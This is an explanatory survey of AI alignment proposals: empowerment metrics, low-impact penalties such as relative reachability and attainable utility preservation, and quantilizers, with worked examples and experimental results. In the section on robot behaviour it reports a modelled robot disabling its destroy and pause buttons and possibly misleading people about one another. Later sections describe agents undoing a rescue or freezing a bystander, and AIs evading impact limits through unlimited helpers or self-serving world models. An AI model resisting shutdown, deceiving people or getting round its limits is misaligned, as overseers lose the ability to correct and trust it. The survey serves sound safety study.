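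Arbital describes CEV as far too hard a target for anyone's first advanced AI, partly because even a phrase like "know more" may conceal value judgements. Combining people's wishes is risky too. Bostrom once proposed settling disagreements between moral views by letting delegates for each view bargain, with a lottery to choose a dictator if the bargaining fails. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agrees with Thomas Cederborg that this fallback could hand the future to a spiteful minority. Suppose 99% of people would use the dictatorship to create a world worth 1 to everybody, while 1% would create a hell worth −100. The lottery is then worth

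$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$$

which is worse than an empty future. The 1% could demand nearly everything in return for giving up their chance to create the hell.

### Counting options in bits

An AI wouldn't need to predict anyone's considered wishes if its objective rewarded people's power to reach goals, whatever those goals turned out to be. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this sort and called it empowerment. It treats the world as a communication channel, with a person's action as the input and the resulting state of the world as the output. Empowerment is the channel's capacity:

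$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\pi}\, I_{\pi}(a;\, s')$$

Here $a$ is the action, $s'$ the resulting state and $\pi$ a way of choosing actions. $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits the action reveals about the state. A person with $k$ buttons has $\log_2 k$ bits if each button leads to a different result, and zero if they all do the same thing. Two buttons that each produce the other's result 10% of the time give about 0.53 bits.

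Christoph Salge and Polani suggested in 2017 that empowerment could replace Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The idea is appealing in the town's case because an AI could work out, without knowing why anyone climbs, that closing the track would take something away from the climbers. However, the measure treats all distinguishable results alike. A person shut in Thorstad's Dreamland who could count any of a million different numbers of sheep would have about 20 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit for a prisoner who could choose between the cell and freedom.

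Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity isn't clearly connected to attaining goals. It also doesn't account for people's mistakes, so a robot that maximised it would offer them as many options as possible. Nor does it provide a rule for weighing one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham build a replacement in several steps.

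### A formula for everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that lives among several people and has no beliefs about what any of them wants. It has a model of how the world changes, a list of goals that each person might have, and a model of how the person would behave given each goal. A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted.

The robot begins with how well person $h$ could attain goal $g$ from state $s$. This capability, $C$, is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the world has reached a final state without it. Otherwise

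$$C_h^{g}(s) = \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\big[C_h^{g}(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount rate below 1. $C$ is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, marked down for delay. If the rate is 0.9, a climber who is certain to reach a summit in three steps has a capability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The expectation takes in the person's likely mistakes and what other people are likely to do.

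The robot then adds up the person's capabilities over all the goals on the list:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

The parameter $\zeta$, which must be above 1, expresses a preference for reliable options. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. Two goals that are certain to be achieved then give $\log_2(1^2 + 1^2) = 1$ bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give $\log_2(4 \times 0.5^2) = 0$ bits. The table compares the result with channel capacity, ignoring delays and mistakes.

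| What the person faces | Channel capacity | Individual power with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two buttons, each with its own certain result | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two buttons, each a coin toss between two results of its own | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One certain result, whatever the person does | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Four equally likely results, whatever the person does | 0 bits | −2 bits |

They chose an exponent of 2 partly for symmetry. A person who can bring about any of four results for certain has 2 bits, while a person who gets one of the four at random has −2. Climbers might dislike the consequences. If the town's road crew could open either two safe walks or four summits that climbers reach half the time, the AI would choose the walks. It would have no other reason to close the summits, since every reachable goal adds to the sum.

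Because the list contains possible goals, the AI gains nothing simply by making people want less. The health maximiser did best by removing the smoker's craving, but here smoking stays on the list even if the smoker no longer wants to smoke. Similarly, Pettit's prisoner couldn't gain power by learning to like the cell.

Next, the robot combines everyone's power into a single figure:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

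A higher $\xi$ gives more protection to the least powerful. Suppose $\xi$ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each. The sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so $P$ is 0. If the AI takes away one person's last choice between two options, that person falls to 0 bits and contributes 1 to the sum instead of 0.5. No gain to the other person can make up for this loss, because they still contribute something however powerful they become, which keeps the sum above 1 and $P$ below 0.

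But with $\xi$ at 1, this holds only if there is one beneficiary. For three people with 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one falls to 0 bits while the other two rise to 3, the sum becomes 1 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 1.25, and the AI would count the lower sum as an improvement. To rule out such exchanges among $n$ people, $\xi$ must be at least $\log_2 n$, which is about 6.6 for a town of 100 and 33 for everyone on Earth. At 33, the AI would attend almost only to the weakest, since a person with 1 bit would weigh as much as eight billion people with 2 bits each.

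The smoker isn't about to lose their last bit, because they can do many things besides smoke, and the formula protects ordinary options much less. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, calculated the trade-offs for an earlier version of the metric, with $\xi$ at 1 and a large number of certain options. Taking one option from a person is acceptable if someone with equally many options gains two, or if someone with twice as many gains five. So the AI could take away the smoker's tobacco if doing so gave two new bus routes to a neighbour with equally many options.

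The last two parts of the metric deal with time and risk:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

The robot's discount rate, $\gamma_r$, sets how much future power counts, which can matter a good deal in teaching. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of whether AI assistants support their users' agency, a model scores well if it helps a student towards an answer without giving it away. Withholding the answer leaves the student with fewer options now but perhaps more next year.

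The parameter $\eta$ penalises uneven power over time, and $\rho$ penalises uncertainty. Suppose both are 1 and there is no discounting. If $P$ is 1 at each of two moments, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the result is 0 bits. If $P$ is 0 and then 2, the average is the same, but the sum is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and the result is −0.32 bits. Similarly, a coin toss between futures worth 0 and 2 bits is worth 0.68 bits, less than their average of 1.

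Finally, the robot maximises $L$ "softly". It chooses each action with a probability proportional to $2^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the long-term score it expects from that action. If $\beta$ is 5, an action that scores one bit higher is 32 times as likely. The robot sometimes takes a lower-scoring action, so it is not strictly a maximiser. Heitzig and Potham chose this design because their metric almost certainly misses something important about power, and a full maximiser might drive whatever is missing to an extreme.

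Heitzig and Potham derive most of these formulas from axioms, such as the rule that adding a goal nobody can reach leaves a person's power unchanged. But the axioms allow three kinds of formula for time and three for risk. They choose the kinds that penalise unevenness and uncertainty because they want a robot that is averse to both.

### How such a robot would behave

Heitzig and Potham prove several results about the robot's behaviour, all for toy models with one person and a few choices. They state them somewhat informally in the main text and give fuller versions in an appendix.

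One result concerns the number of options the robot should offer to somebody who makes mistakes. If $\beta_h$ measures how reliably the person picks what they want, the best number is about

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta_h} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

With $\beta_h$ at 3 and $\zeta$ at 2, the robot prefers to offer 19 options. This is fewer than a robot maximising channel capacity would offer, but it's still a lot. The person gets the option they want only about 53% of the time, compared with 83% if there were 5 options. The robot prefers 19 because the extra goals more than make up for the errors under its objective, but the person may not agree.

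The robot also asks for confirmation. If the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and $\gamma_h$ is 0.99, the robot asks once and then obeys. Obeying at once would give the person a capability of 0.891 for the goal they actually have. One request for confirmation raises this to 0.964, but a second lowers it to 0.958, because the person may make a mistake while confirming and have to start again.

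The robot will commit to its actions in advance if it can. In the model, a perfectly rational person thinks the robot might do anything it hasn't ruled out, so the robot helps that person plan by committing to what it would have done anyway. For example, climbers in the town would get more out of an open track if they knew it would still be open next month.

The robot's response to being switched off is more troubling. In this model, the robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings it disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects the person to use either button too often or overestimates the value of its help. In one calculation, the person has 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without it. If there is also a real chance of the person destroying the robot, it allows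 pausing only if it expects them to press pause on fewer than about one step in eleven. The model treats presses as random events with a known frequency, so the robot can't learn from a press that something has gone wrong. People may most want to stop a robot that overestimates the value of its help, but such a robot would also be the most likely to disable the pause button.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest, without formal analysis, that the robot would usually split resources equally and follow social norms that help people attain their goals. They say it might also mislead people about one another. For example, if each of the town's fishermen will hold back only if he believes the others will, the robot could increase everyone's power by spreading that belief even when it is false. They suggest discouraging this with a penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other and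 what the robot itself predicts.

They also expect the robot to supply the means of self-harm only if it believes the person most probably won't use them that way. A robot that classed tobacco as a means of self-harm would therefore supply it mainly to people who weren't going to smoke. The smoker's ability to smoke counts in favour of supplying tobacco, but the years of power they would lose by smoking count against it.

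### Agents trained to empower people

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested the earlier version of their metric in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated human. A locked door stood between the human and a green square. The robot didn't know that the human wanted to reach the square, and its list of the human's possible goals included every open cell. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then get out of the way, so the metric can produce useful help even when the robot doesn't know the person's goal. Because there was only one human, the experiment couldn't test the rules for sharing power among people. Heitzig and Potham plan to test the approach in larger settings.

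Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied a related idea to coding assistants. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence on the result while typing a line that anyone could have predicted, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To train it, they took existing programs, cut each one at a random point and used a language model to estimate the probability of the text that followed. The assistant learned to supply the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold.

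They first tried it on 554 competitive programming problems, with another language model playing the programmer. With this assistant, the programmer solved on average 192% more problems than with one that had learned from the same programs in a more ordinary way. They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people, who worked on a problem alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, this one and an untrained model limited to short suggestions.

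| | Trained to empower | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People evidently liked an assistant that stopped at the right point, although they still rejected more than nine suggestions in ten. However, Ellis and colleagues trained it on a rough estimate of an upper limit on the programmer's influence, rather than on empowerment itself. That estimate depends on how predictable the next words are, so a better predictor would leave less of the program to the programmer. That may be welcome in code, but an assistant trained the same way could also leave a smoker less say over the next cigarette, because that choice is highly predictable too.

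Both experiments involved only the person who received the help. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander. On a 5 × 5 grid, a user and a bystander each walk towards goals that reappear elsewhere once reached, while an assistant moves boxes that can block the way. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's influence over the state of the grid three steps later, and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. They tested, on 100 random layouts for each level of ability, whether the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

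| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses: user's empowerment | Bystander loses: user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push stopped on the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user's goal never appeared there. The largest difference came when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to prevent it. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the empowerment assistant had less reason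 to intervene.

The percentages measure how often bystanders lost influence, not how much. Even so, the results count against a simple link between ability and harm, because the most capable assistant harmed bystanders least often under one objective and most often under the other. The results also show that rewarding an assistant for empowering one person leaves everyone else unprotected.

An assistant whose objective gave equal weight to the bystander's empowerment increased the bystander's influence in 52% of 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. Yang and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth about whom to favour, so the assistant's designer has to choose the weights.

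### Which goals and which people

An AI that maximises a stand-in for autonomy has a reason to raise the stand-in by whatever means is easiest. The forum post *Freedom Is All We Need* proposes maximising how free people feel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lists ways an AI could cheat. It could talk people into feeling free, drug them, implant something in their brains or rig the survey.

Those tricks would work less well against Heitzig and Potham's metric, which scores what people can do. Its weakness is that the score depends on which goals are listed. If each flavour of ice cream counted as a goal, someone who could choose any of 1,000 flavours but decide nothing else would have about 10 bits, while someone free to decide whether to marry, move away, change jobs and have children would have 4 bits. An AI could then raise the town's score much more easily by offering ice cream than by giving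 people a say over their lives.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others. They describe an alternative that makes every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write the list. The count then depends on how finely the AI's model divides up the world. They warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and goal lists, and so lead to wishful thinking.

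Heitzig and Potham mention the possibility of giving more weight to goals that people probably have, which would solve the ice cream problem. But if the AI counted smoking for less once the smoker stopped wanting to smoke, it could again gain by changing the smoker's mind. A list of goals that ignores what people actually want removes that incentive, but it can give a trivial option as much weight as the one a person has built their life around.

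Someone also has to decide who counts and how much. *Freedom Is All We Need* would give older people's scores more weight, up to a certain age. Heitzig and Potham treat all humans alike, but their metric leaves out animals and other AIs, and they expect disputes over who counts as human. They also foresee problems of population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes that contain different numbers of people. Under their formula, two people with 1 bit each give a total power of 0, and a third person with 1 bit lowers it to −0.58. An AI that applied this formula to a changing population would therefore have a reason to discourage births, whereas a welfare maximiser might fill the town with new people.

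Heitzig and Potham also mention a more modest use for the metric. An AI could serve its user in the ordinary way and rule out any action that would reduce humanity's total power in the long run.

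## The case for limiting what the AI changes

Years before Heitzig and Potham suggested using their metric to limit an AI with an ordinary task, other researchers had proposed similar limits. Most of these were based on how much the AI changes overall rather than on human power. If an AI's objective penalizes any large change, nobody has to list everything the residents care about. The town's AI would still print leaflets and run a clinic, but it would leave the shops, the mountain track and the smoker's mind mostly unchanged.

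### A price on changing the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the utility function

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ scores the task, $R$ is a penalty for the AI's effect on the world, and $\mu$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. They would cap $u$, so that extra success at the task could never pay for an enormous effect, and leave $R$ without a cap. An AI with the task of making paperclips would then make a few more paperclips and otherwise do nothing disruptive.

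The AI needs a baseline to measure its effect against. Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. To make that a real possibility, they would send the starting signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI forecasts the world if the signal gets through and if it is blocked, and $R$ grows with the gap between the two forecasts.

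Every act rearranges atoms, so the forecasts have to leave out most of the detail. Armstrong and Levinstein would describe the world with millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. These don't have to matter for their own sake, but together they make it hard for an AI to gain much power without disturbing at least one of them. Comparing forecasts also avoids counting accidents that the AI couldn't foresee. If it gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and this tips a very close election, the effect is large but the AI couldn't have predicted it.

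Limiting what an AI changes requires deciding which changes count. In *Low-impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, Naiff and Goel describe a problem that Armstrong raised. An AI notices that it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If it measures impact by the mass it displaces, killing everyone is trivial by comparison. A useful measure therefore has to reflect at least roughly what people care about. Naiff and Goel think this is easier to specify than the whole of human values, since even Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a big change. They suggest counting an act as large if anyone would consider it large. That would protect people with unusual concerns, but one very sensitive person could rule out almost everything the AI might do.

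### Choosing the baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured change by what an agent could still bring about. Let $\text{reach}(x, y)$ be 1 if the agent is already in state $y$, 0 if it can never get there from $x$, and otherwise a number that shrinks with each step it needs. The penalty for being in state $s$ when the baseline is $s'$ is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set $S$:

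$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\big(\text{reach}(s', y) - \text{reach}(s, y),\, 0\big)$$

An older measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases was no larger than for breaking one. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred, because that makes more states unreachable. It also allows necessary damage if the task is valuable enough, so an agent can break eggs to make an omelette but still has a reason to walk around a vase when crossing a room.

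Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in small grid worlds, where a simulated agent moved from square to square. Using the state of the world when the agent started as the baseline worked badly whenever somebody else was making changes. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry human. Eating the sushi couldn't be undone, so the agent took the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. An AI with this baseline might stop the town's residents from cutting down a tree or selling a house.

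Their next baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The agent left the sushi alone, but it failed a second test, where it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a change. After collecting its reward, the agent therefore put the vase back on the belt to break. By the same logic, a medical AI might cure a patient and then let the illness return.

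Turner and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the new baseline includes the intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. The table shows how relative reachability did with each baseline, in the version that counts states as less reachable if they take longer to reach. In the third test, the agent had to move a box without wedging it in a corner.

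| Test | Starting state | Never acting | Not acting at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Keep the rescued vase safe | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Keep the box out of the corner | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Krakovna and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty in each test using a score, hidden from the agent, that measured how well it satisfied the designers' true preferences. The experiment therefore shows that a good setting exists in these worlds, but a town council would not have such a score to help find one.

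The repaired baseline still missed delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and it breaks two steps later, the baseline includes the break too, because by then the vase is already on its way. Krakovna and colleagues dealt with this by comparing forecasts of what would follow each choice if the agent did nothing afterwards. But doing nothing can be disastrous in some tasks. A self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it stopped steering, and an agent compared against a crash gets no penalty for spilling coffee inside the car. Following the road would be a better default, but they found no general way to define a sensible default for every task.

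Some undoing is also desirable. A robot that opens the front door to fetch the groceries should close it again, but the step-by-step baseline gives it no reason to. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans several steps together and compares the whole block with inaction. The agent would then clean up after itself in the short run without trying to reverse changes that people had long relied on.

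All of these baselines take as given the room people already have. If a resident is housebound when the AI arrives, a penalty for change gives the AI no reason to help them get out, and may even discourage it from helping.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the reachability of states with the agent's ability to do well at a set of other goals, which they call auxiliary goals. These goals can be random. The hope is that an agent that stays about as able to pursue many arbitrary goals will also stay able to pursue the one its designers should have given it. In a slightly simplified form that Turner used a year later, attainable utility preservation (AUP) gives the agent this reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$:

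$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$R$ is the reward for the task, $N$ is the number of auxiliary goals, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the highest score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal. The penalty is the average change in these expected scores, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

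Suppose a robot has to get past a crate. It can shove it into a corner, where the crate will get stuck, or take a slightly slower route and push it aside.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Push into corner | Push aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate in the middle of the room | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Crate by the window | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Robot at the door | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Robot at the shelf | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
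| **Average change from doing nothing** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If $\lambda$ is 1 and the task reward is 0.5 for the quick route, 0.4 for the slow one and 0 for staying put, then wedging the crate in the corner on the quick route scores 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Pushing it aside on the slow route scores 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the robot takes the slow route. It would take the quick route if $\lambda$ were below 1/3 and stay put if $\lambda$ were above 4.

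The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, even though people wouldn't mind a robot becoming better at helping. Gains are included because an agent that is about to be switched off will lose nearly all its ability to pursue other goals if it does nothing, so disabling the switch counts as a large gain. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP and several variants in five small grid worlds, using 30 random auxiliary goals. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a human, disabling its off-switch, undoing its own rescue of a vase, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

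| Agent | Crate | Human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, never-acting baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalty on losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, never-acting baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

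Most of AUP's advantage over relative reachability came from its baseline and counting gains. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same two changes. The successful AUP agent had a perfect model of its world and could plan nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared only one step at a time and missed most of the delayed effect.

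*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on John Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned rewards for building or removing certain cells, and its reward did not depend on what happened to the fragile green patterns in its way. It had only one auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated after the agent had moved around at random.

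| Task | Green patterns disturbed, compared with an unpenalised agent | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder agent that paid a penalty for every cell that differed from the start protected the patterns better than AUP in two of the tasks, although it earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. AUP coped much better with a world that changed by itself, which matters for any AI that operates among people. But AUP still disturbed many patterns in the same levels it had trained on. When Turner and colleagues raised the penalty far enough, the AUP agent stopped moving.

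### Whose options the penalty protects

Both relative reachability and AUP measure what the AI itself can still do, as Heitzig and Potham also point out. This hardly matters for some damage, such as a smashed vase, because the AI loses the use of the vase along with everyone else. But if the town's AI locks the mountain track and keeps the key, it can still get a climber to the summit by unlocking the gate, so its own ability to bring about "somebody is on the summit" barely changes. The penalty is therefore close to zero, even though the climbers can no longer get there by their own choice.

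The gap widens as the AI becomes more capable. Naiff and Goel point out that a powerful enough agent can change a great deal and still be able to reach its goals, because it has so many ways of reaching them. An AI that could rebuild any house in a day would lose very little by this measure if it knocked one down.

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead gives an agent a bonus at the end of its task, based on how well other agents can be expected to do in the world it leaves behind. A "caring coefficient", $\alpha$, scales the bonus. The agent doesn't need to know exactly who the others are or what they want, but it does need a range of possibilities and a probability for each.

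In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a workshop that had only one key. Each agent lost a point for every step it took, and another 100 if it couldn't finish. One agent learned what to do, while the other followed a fixed routine.

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
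| Between 1/90 and 1 | Puts the key back | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key, but doing so saves the second agent 90, so even a slight concern for others is enough reason to return it. An agent that considered only its own abilities would not have had that reason.

An agent can care about others and still interfere with them. Alamdari and colleagues describe an agent whose neighbour loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through the garden. With a weight of 1 on the neighbour, the agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, because one more trespass would count as a loss of 10 × 20 = 200. The fence forces a third agent to take the long way too, so the first agent has settled a dispute between two others by taking an option away from one of them.

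Experiments have also tested a reward that counts only harm. An agent with this reward lost points for making anyone worse off but gained none for making anyone better off. When several other agents wanted to play with the same doll, it left the doll where it was, because any move would have made one of them worse off. An agent that maximised the others' average prospects moved the doll closer to most of them, and one that looked after the worst-off moved it towards whoever was furthest away. Only the harm-only reward limits the agent's effects, because the other two give it a new objective to maximise.

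*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), a later paper on the same approach, says an AI should protect other agents' agency "in service of the social welfare of the collective". That makes agency a means to welfare, so an AI could have less reason to protect people's agency once it could produce more welfare on its own than people could by acting for themselves.

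*Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, deals more directly with leaving room for others. It counts the goals that other agents could reach before the AI acted but can't reach afterwards. In its example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and animals can't cross the oil. A beaver might want a tree or some wood, and a raccoon might want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals. If it uses its limited ability to clean up, it can get there while blocking only one.

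The raccoon then has to take a different route to the fountain. Klassen and colleagues count this separately, as an effect on its plans rather than its goals, and the better route still spoils two of the three plans. Similarly, a smoker whose nearest shop closes has to change plans but can still buy cigarettes elsewhere. The AI can weight each goal by how likely somebody is to pursue it, or it can also give weight to goals that nobody is expected to choose, to preserve the freedom to choose them. The second option suits the climbers better, since there may be only a few of them.

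Both groups simplify the problem by letting the AI finish before anyone else acts, or by giving the other agents fixed behaviour. Alamdari and colleagues also admit that they haven't shown how to get a realistic picture of other people's prospects, or how to compare agents' scores when the scales differ.

### Ways around the limit

An AI could get around a limit on its own effects and abilities by building a helper that isn't limited. Naiff and Goel summarise Armstrong's analysis of this loophole. If the measure penalises the AI for becoming more able, as AUP does, the AI can create a separate, more able agent to do the work, as long as it doesn't control that agent directly. It could equally persuade a human to do the work. Penalising only losses of ability avoids this weakness, but it allows the AI to gain power openly.

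One repair is to measure the state of the world, as Armstrong and Levinstein do with their billions of variables, because a locked track would then count no matter who locked it. Measuring the climbers' abilities would help for the same reason. The penalty would still depend on the AI's prediction of what its helper will do. Naiff and Goel warn that an AI would have a reason to adjust its model of the world until its plans looked harmless, and they found little research on how to prevent this.

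Many small effects can also add up. If a thousand shopping assistants each steer one customer away from the town's tobacconist, each has changed little, but the shop closes. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce. This might stop a group of AIs from deliberately dividing a large change among themselves, but it's harder to see how it would save the shop, since the assistants never needed to cooperate. Armstrong and Levinstein call the idea a patch, and warn that people stop patching when they can't think of more objections, which may be long before the design is safe.

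### Getting any use out of a limited AI

An AI that changes nothing is no use to the town, so the natural procedure is to start with a penalty so strong that the AI does nothing, then gradually weaken it until the AI does something helpful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. The council might weaken the penalty a million times with no result, and the next reduction might take the AI past useful behaviour into dangerous behaviour. For some tasks, there may be no setting that is both safe and useful. People would report and discuss anything a powerful AI did, and if the AI could foresee this, even a small useful act would count as a large effect.

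They therefore look for ways to allow the particular effects that people want. The simplest is to exempt the AI's message to its users from the penalty. This blocks other routes to influence but doesn't make the message safe, and a persuasive message might be enough for the AI to gain that influence.

A more careful version of the limit exempts only a specified success. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random process would have picked one if the AI had never been switched on. The owners will announce whether their stock beat all the others. The AI compares the world in which it chose the winning stock with one in which the random process happened to choose it (a one-in-a-thousand chance). It can make the winning choice much more likely, but otherwise it has to leave the world as it would have been if the random process had chosen the winner.

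Armstrong and Levinstein propose an arrangement for deflecting an asteroid on its way to Earth. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each calculate one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser. Alice cares only about the possible worlds in which Bob is switched off. In those worlds the laser will miss without the second coordinate, so giving the correct first coordinate has little effect, and Alice gives it. Bob reasons in the same way about Alice. The laser hits the asteroid, although neither AI has planned for a world in which that happens. The arrangement would break down if Alice and Bob were robots that could meet, because each plans as if the other is off and would have to find some other explanation for seeing it.

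All of this would be hard to apply to a town's health. People can specify a stock pick or a coordinate in advance, but better health changes how long people live, what they do and what they spend, and the penalty would count many of those changes. The limit was meant to spare the council from spelling out which improvements it wanted, but the stronger the limit, the more the council would have to spell out.

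### Optimising less hard

Designers could make the AI less determined to get the highest possible score, rather than penalise particular changes. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. If the town's AI needs an expected 36 healthy years for the smoker, it may stop the tobacco deliveries or work on the smoker's mind, but it can't choose warnings, which give only 32. With a target of 30, it could print warnings, but the rule would also allow it to do something worse. A modest target can also justify extreme measures if the AI tries to be nearly certain of meeting it, since there is always a chance that people will interfere.

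A quantilizer chooses at random among fairly good options. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the danger with an AI that has to make money on the stock market, even if that crashes the market. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a sensible human trader might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks one at random, weighted by its probability in the base distribution.

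This limits the risk from harmful actions, even if nobody knows which ones they are:

$$P_{\text{quantilizer}}(\text{harm}) \le \frac{P_{\text{base}}(\text{harm})}{q}$$

Imagine a million equally likely actions, one of which would crash the market. If $q$ is 1%, the quantilizer picks at random from the best 10,000. In the worst case, the harmful action is among them, and the quantilizer has a one in 10,000 chance of picking it. A maximiser would certainly pick it if it had the highest score. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, whereas optimising as hard as possible might mean choosing only from bad apples.

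The bound is much less helpful if the base distribution is already harmful. If officials would close the mountain track in 2% of their plans, and closing it scores well, every plan in the top 1% could involve closing it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also raises the question of where a trustworthy distribution would come from. One source is records of human behaviour, but some human plans are harmless only because people can't carry them out. A trader who planned to buy all the wheat in the world would fail, but a capable AI with the same plan might succeed.

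Difficult tasks are another problem. If only one human plan in ten million would cure a certain disease, the quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in ten million to have a good chance of finding it. The bound on a harm with a base probability of one in a million is then 10, which offers no protection because probabilities can't exceed 1. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If the AI makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

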